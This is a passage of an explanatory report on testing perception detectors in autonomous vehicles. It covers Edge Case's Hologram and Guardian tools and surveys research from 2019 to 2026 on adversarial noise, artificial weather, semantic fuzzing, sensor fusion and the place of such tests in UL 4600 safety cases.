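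The resellers' undated pages don't show whether Ansys still sells SCADE Vision. eCon Engineering says SCADE Vision has automatic code generation, a feature of other SCADE products that Ansys's descriptions of SCADE Vision do not include, so its page is a poor guide to what a customer could buy. Ansys does not appear to have announced the product's withdrawal. It has probably stopped promoting SCADE Vision and may have stopped selling it, but a product can stay on a price list for years without new features.

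Edge Case Research, which now calls itself Edge Case, has moved from testing detectors to managing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for its intended use. Wagner had already said in the 2019 announcement that Hologram and Ansys's tools could support safety cases together. By February 2023 the company was proposing a product for managing them. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (Cârlan, 2023) describes the product as a way to trace requirements, track hazards and coordinate tests.

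In 2026 Edge Case launched Guardian, a platform that links a system's designs, hazard analyses and test results so engineers can see how a change in one part affects the risk of the whole. According to Help Net Security's *Edge Case launches Guardian, an AI platform for tracking risk*, the company had signed six customer agreements by the launch, in commercial and defence work. Nathan Parker is now chief executive. The article does not mention Hologram or any comparison of detector runs, though a developer could presumably file the results of such a comparison in Guardian as evidence.

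Guardian has a named customer, the self-driving truck company Torc. Torc (2025) had already announced that Edge Case would independently assess its safety case. Torc says it looks for edge cases by comparing its simulated training data with its road data, in a project with Stanford University, and by recreating real crashes in simulation. It does not mention Hologram or SCADE Vision in its account of that work.

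## What later research says about the method, 2019 to 2026

Without an independent test of Hologram, the best evidence on its method comes from studies of its underlying assumption that a detector whose output changes when an image changes slightly is also likely to fail on the road. The studies partly support this assumption. Sensitivity to small changes is widespread, and training that reduces it usually improves performance in bad weather, but none of the studies measured how often a sensitive detector leads to dangerous driving.

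### Adversarial noise and ordinary blur

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong answer. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker lowers the score of the correct answer, then shifts it that way. Each shift is too small to see, but the effects add up. In a simplified network that gives a million pixels equal weight, shifting every pixel by one unit in the direction that lowers the score changes it by a million units. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about a thousand.

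In July 2018 Koopman pointed out on his blog that plain blur or haze can defeat a perception system without such an attack. This is more worrying for everyday safety, since fog occurs without an attacker. It also makes testing easier, because a tester can blur footage without knowing how a customer's network works internally.

A network that is more resistant to attack isn't necessarily more resistant to haze. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared two small networks that read speed-limit signs. They modelled haze by replacing each pixel x with (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the haze colour and ε runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (only haze). On one image, the second network withstood worst-case pixel changes three times as large as the first did, but it failed at ε = 0.525, while the first lasted until 0.623. On another image, the two were equally resistant to attack, but one tolerated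 twice as much haze as the other. The comparison covered only 30 images, and reading a cropped sign is much easier than finding one in a street.

Paterson and colleagues also found that recognition of one of the seven speed signs seemed almost immune to haze, because the two most accurate networks identified even a blank, haze-coloured image as that sign. In Hologram's comparison of two runs, any answer that a network gives regardless of the picture would also look robust.

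### The 2019 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues measured how common the problem was among standard detectors of the time. They applied 15 corruptions, including blur, noise, snow and fog, at five strengths each to three public image collections. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines misses and false positives across all confidence thresholds into a number from 0 to 100.

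Most detectors kept between 30% and 60% of their original score. The score of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 80.5 to 48.6 on the easiest collection and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with many small objects.

These averages include strong corruptions, so they provide little evidence about the barely visible changes that Hologram used. The size of a change also predicted the damage poorly. Fog, which alters nearly every pixel but leaves outlines intact, did less harm than impulse noise, which alters only a few scattered pixels.

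The researchers recovered part of the loss by adding to the training data a copy of each image repainted in the texture of a randomly chosen painting, which pushes a network to rely on shapes. Faster R-CNN's score on the corrupted Cityscapes images rose 41%, from 12.2 to 17.2, and its score on clean images hardly changed.

The gains were much smaller on real driving images from another collection, so robustness to artificial changes carried over only slightly to real ones. The detector trained on clear weather alone scored 23.6 in snow, and training with the repainted images raised this to 24.2. At night the score rose from 21.5 to 22.5. Rain barely affected the score with either kind of training, but many of the "rainy" images showed only wet roads.

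### What rival methods need and what they find

Altering pixels is only one of several ways to look for perception failures.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Altering pixels and comparing two runs, as in Hologram | Unlabelled footage | Detections that a slight change upsets |
| Altering the content of a scene | Labelled images | Errors caused by new combinations of objects |
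| Searching for likely failures in simulated weather | Labelled recordings and a weather model | Errors that develop over several frames |
| Comparing sensors | Unlabelled recordings from at least two sensors | Objects that one sensor misses and another detects |

In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (2022), Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan built tests like those Edge Case Research had first described for Hologram. Their software cut cars and people out of labelled street photographs, pasted them into other photographs and updated the labels to match. It also recoloured cars. They ran 150,000 altered images through five leading networks that assign a class to every pixel.

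In 1,210 cases, a network's accuracy fell by at least one percentage point. Adding a car caused 877 of these drops, and recolouring a car caused 53. In one image, a pasted-in person hid part of a bus, and the network then classified the bus as a train. Blurring the original photograph might not have revealed that weakness.

Some of the altered images were unrealistic, with cars of the wrong size or on top of pedestrians. The two networks with the most failures also ranked highest on the ordinary benchmark. When the researchers reviewed the images that lowered these two networks' scores by more than ten points, they rejected about half as unrealistic.

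In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues looked for failures that develop over time. They added simulated rain, which removes some laser reflections and creates false ones, to 123 lidar recordings of clear-weather scenes. A search program tried many sequences of these disturbances to find the most probable ones that made the perception system fail. A failure meant losing track of a vehicle, misplacing it by more than two metres or mispredicting its future position by more than 15 metres. In heavy rain, the failure rate was 51% with the search and 25% with random sampling. In lighter rain, the rates were 32% and 22%.

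In a simpler experiment, the program removed 15 laser points from the front of one car. The system still detected the car but rotated its estimated heading by almost 180 degrees and predicted that it would drive the opposite way. A two-run comparison that checked only classes, boxes and scores could have counted this as a stable detection.

Comparing sensors needs no labels, but it assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose a lidar detects 800 pedestrians and the camera detects 760 of them. If the assumption holds, the 800 are a fair sample of all pedestrians, so the camera detects about 95% of pedestrians overall. If both sensors tend to miss people half hidden by parked cars, the sample leaves many of them out and the 95% estimate is too high.

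### Studies of driving and weather, 2025 and 2026

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of perturbation from the literature and tested 32. They strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer make out the scene, then tested it at five lower strengths. One network, SegFormer, assigned a class to every pixel in computer-generated street scenes. Another, DAVE-2, drove a car along ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Without perturbations, SegFormer's average overlap with the labels was 0.66 and DAVE-2 completed every road.

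| Perturbation | SegFormer's overlap with labels | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 94% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise was among the worst perturbations for SegFormer but hardly affected the driving. Sharpening had no effect on SegFormer, yet it made DAVE-2 fail on 40% of its drives in the Udacity simulator. A tester therefore can't assume that a perturbation that degrades one network will degrade another. This doesn't prove that perception errors are harmless to driving, because the two networks do different jobs. Lambertenghi and colleagues attributed the gap between the simulators mainly to differences in how they model a car's movement.

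Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, used a method very close to Hologram's. They ran a detector on a clear image, added artificial weather in steps of 2.5%, and recorded the first strength at which the detector either changed an object's class or drew a box that no longer overlapped enough with the original one.

Four detectors were tested on 100 images under seven weather and lighting conditions. On average, Faster R-CNN first failed when the condition reached 71.9% strength, YOLOv11s at 43.5%, YOLOv5s at 43.0% and Detectron2 at 39.6%. YOLOv11s did slightly better overall than the older YOLOv5s but worse in snow, where it first failed at an average of 15.1%, compared with 19.3% for YOLOv5s.

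Pettersen and Zhu suggested that such averages could help set safe operating limits, such as 70% fog for Faster R-CNN. But a detector that fails at 50% fog on half the images and at 90% on the rest also averages 70%, and it would fail on half the images well before reaching that limit. They acknowledged that a limit should account for this spread, and that somebody must first convert "70% fog" into visibility in metres. They also compared only the best-recognised object in each image, so they could miss a detector's failure to detect a pedestrian if it still detected a nearby car.

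In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged detectors by whether a simulated car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph could still stop in time. They calculated its stopping distance in metres as sr/3.6 + s²/(250f), where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the road's friction coefficient. With a one-second reaction time, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. If the detector finds the sign at 35 metres, the car can therefore stop in time only on the dry road.

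The team tested five detectors on 972 combinations of weather and obstructions, then on 1,056 harsher ones. To pass, the detectors had to reach an average confidence of 0.75 by the stopping distance on a dry road and maintain it. Many scenarios caused no trouble. Of the weather conditions, fog and low light impaired the detectors most.

In one clear-weather scenario, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The average confidence was near zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction, so it would reach the sign at about the moment the brakes came on.

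### Realism and retraining

All these tests use artificial weather, which may not resemble real weather. In Pettersen and Zhu's experiment, every detector's confidence dropped sharply at the lightest snow setting and recovered as the snow got heavier. Real snow is unlikely to have this effect, so the fault was probably in the software that drew it. The NIST team's simulator simplified the weather and left out the blur that a real camera produces at speed.

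Realism matters less for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often they cause failures. If a detector loses a plainly visible pedestrian after a slight blur, the detection was fragile, whether or not a real lens would blur the image that way. The NIST team also made two real drives towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it. At 25 mph, the average confidence was near zero at the 19-metre stopping distance and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. This resembles the late detections in the simulator, though two drives are too few to check the simulator's numbers.

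Retraining may also teach a network to cope with the test's version of fog but leave it weak in real fog. The most encouraging evidence against this comes from Lambertenghi and colleagues, who retrained SegFormer on perturbed images. Its overlap with the labels rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in simulated fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in simulated rain. The training images included a simple fog filter but no rain filter, so the improvement in rain can't come from practice on the same effect.

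After retraining, DAVE-2 completed 78% of its drives in rain, up from 42%, but its steering became less steady in most conditions. The retrained networks had also seen new scenes or roads, and the researchers did not compare them with networks retrained on the same material without perturbations. Some of the improvement may come from this extra material, since the networks also did better in clear weather.

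Pettersen and Zhu found a limit to such gains in detectors a student racing team had trained to find traffic cones. Training on artificial weather raised the average weather strength at which the detectors first failed, from 83.9% to 89.6%, but further training brought no improvement. Every retrained version did worse than the original in snow.

Retraining can also fail. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a news report about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to drive directly from sensor data, because engineers then struggle to work out which new data would correct an unwanted behavior. Whatever the cause, a developer who retrains a detector on Hologram's findings should test it on real scenes not used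 in training.

### Sensor fusion and brief misses

Many autonomous vehicles combine cameras with lidar and radar, so another sensor may detect what the camera misses. If a camera and a lidar each independently miss one pedestrian in 100, both miss the same person once in 10,000. But if the lidar also misses half the people the camera misses, both miss one person in 200, which is 50 times as often. Koopman wants each sensor's misses counted separately. Because misses can overlap in this way, he also advised developers in *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)* to record every case in which two of three sensors miss the same object, even if the third detects it and the vehicle drives perfectly.

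A miss may also be too short to matter. In the NIST team's other real drive, at 10 mph, the average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 about ten metres from the sign. It rose above 0.75 again at about seven metres, just before the six-metre stopping distance. The dip lasted roughly a second, and software that retained earlier detections could have kept track of the sign, though in the 25 mph drive there was no earlier detection to retain. Vassilev and colleagues still called the dip unsafe, because a vehicle that stops detecting a sign might release its brakes.

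The number of misses in a test matters less than how long they last and how far away the object is. Koopman recommended logging how often and for how long a vehicle's tracking has to fill the gaps left by misses. A developer could apply this to Hologram's flags by ranking a two-second miss near a crossing above a dozen single-frame misses of distant objects.

### A place in the safety case

Koopman was the principal author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020. The standard requires developers to present a safety case. They choose their own perception tests and must argue that the evidence is good enough.

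A tool like Hologram is best suited to challenging the claims in a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that the camera reliably detects pedestrians in light haze. If adding slight haze to recorded scenes makes the detector miss pedestrians in 40 of them, the developer has to fix the detector, narrow the claim or show that the vehicle is safe anyway. If the tool flags nothing, the claim is still unproven, because the detector may make the same mistake with and without the added haze. The developer would also need miss rates from a labelled sample of real haze.

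The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements used to detect when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. The rate of weak detections could be one of them. If that rate rose from two an hour to ten after a fleet moved to a new city, engineers would have a reason to investigate before anyone had labelled any video frames from that city.

### New combinations of familiar things

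In his 2026 essay, Koopman defines edge cases as things that are missing or too rare in the training data, however common they are on the road. He says his team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. This resembles the failure involving a worker in a yellow vest that the Ansys article describes, though Koopman doesn't say which tool his team used.

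Other edge cases contain only familiar objects. A scene with a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and one with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole both contain a person, a pole and a sign. At the fixed sign, the vehicle should stop, let the pedestrian cross if necessary and then drive on. For the worker, it should wait until the sign turns to "slow". If a detector found the person and the sign in both scenes, with and without blur, Hologram's comparison would flag nothing, even though the vehicle could still do the wrong thing.

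Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew in early 2026 that general vision software copes fairly well with odd sights, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He considered human behaviour harder to handle because the vehicle has to reason about it, and he doubted that any company could collect every case in advance.

Koopman doubts it too, and argues that robotaxis will need remote human assistants for a long time. This requires the vehicle to recognise when it needs help, and he warns that networks tend to be overconfident in these cases. Comparing runs might help with some of them. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe earlier monitoring systems that alter each camera frame during the drive and treat a large change in the network's output as a warning. Such a monitor could trigger a call for help when a detection is fragile, but it would give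 no warning about the construction worker if the network misread the scene with confidence.
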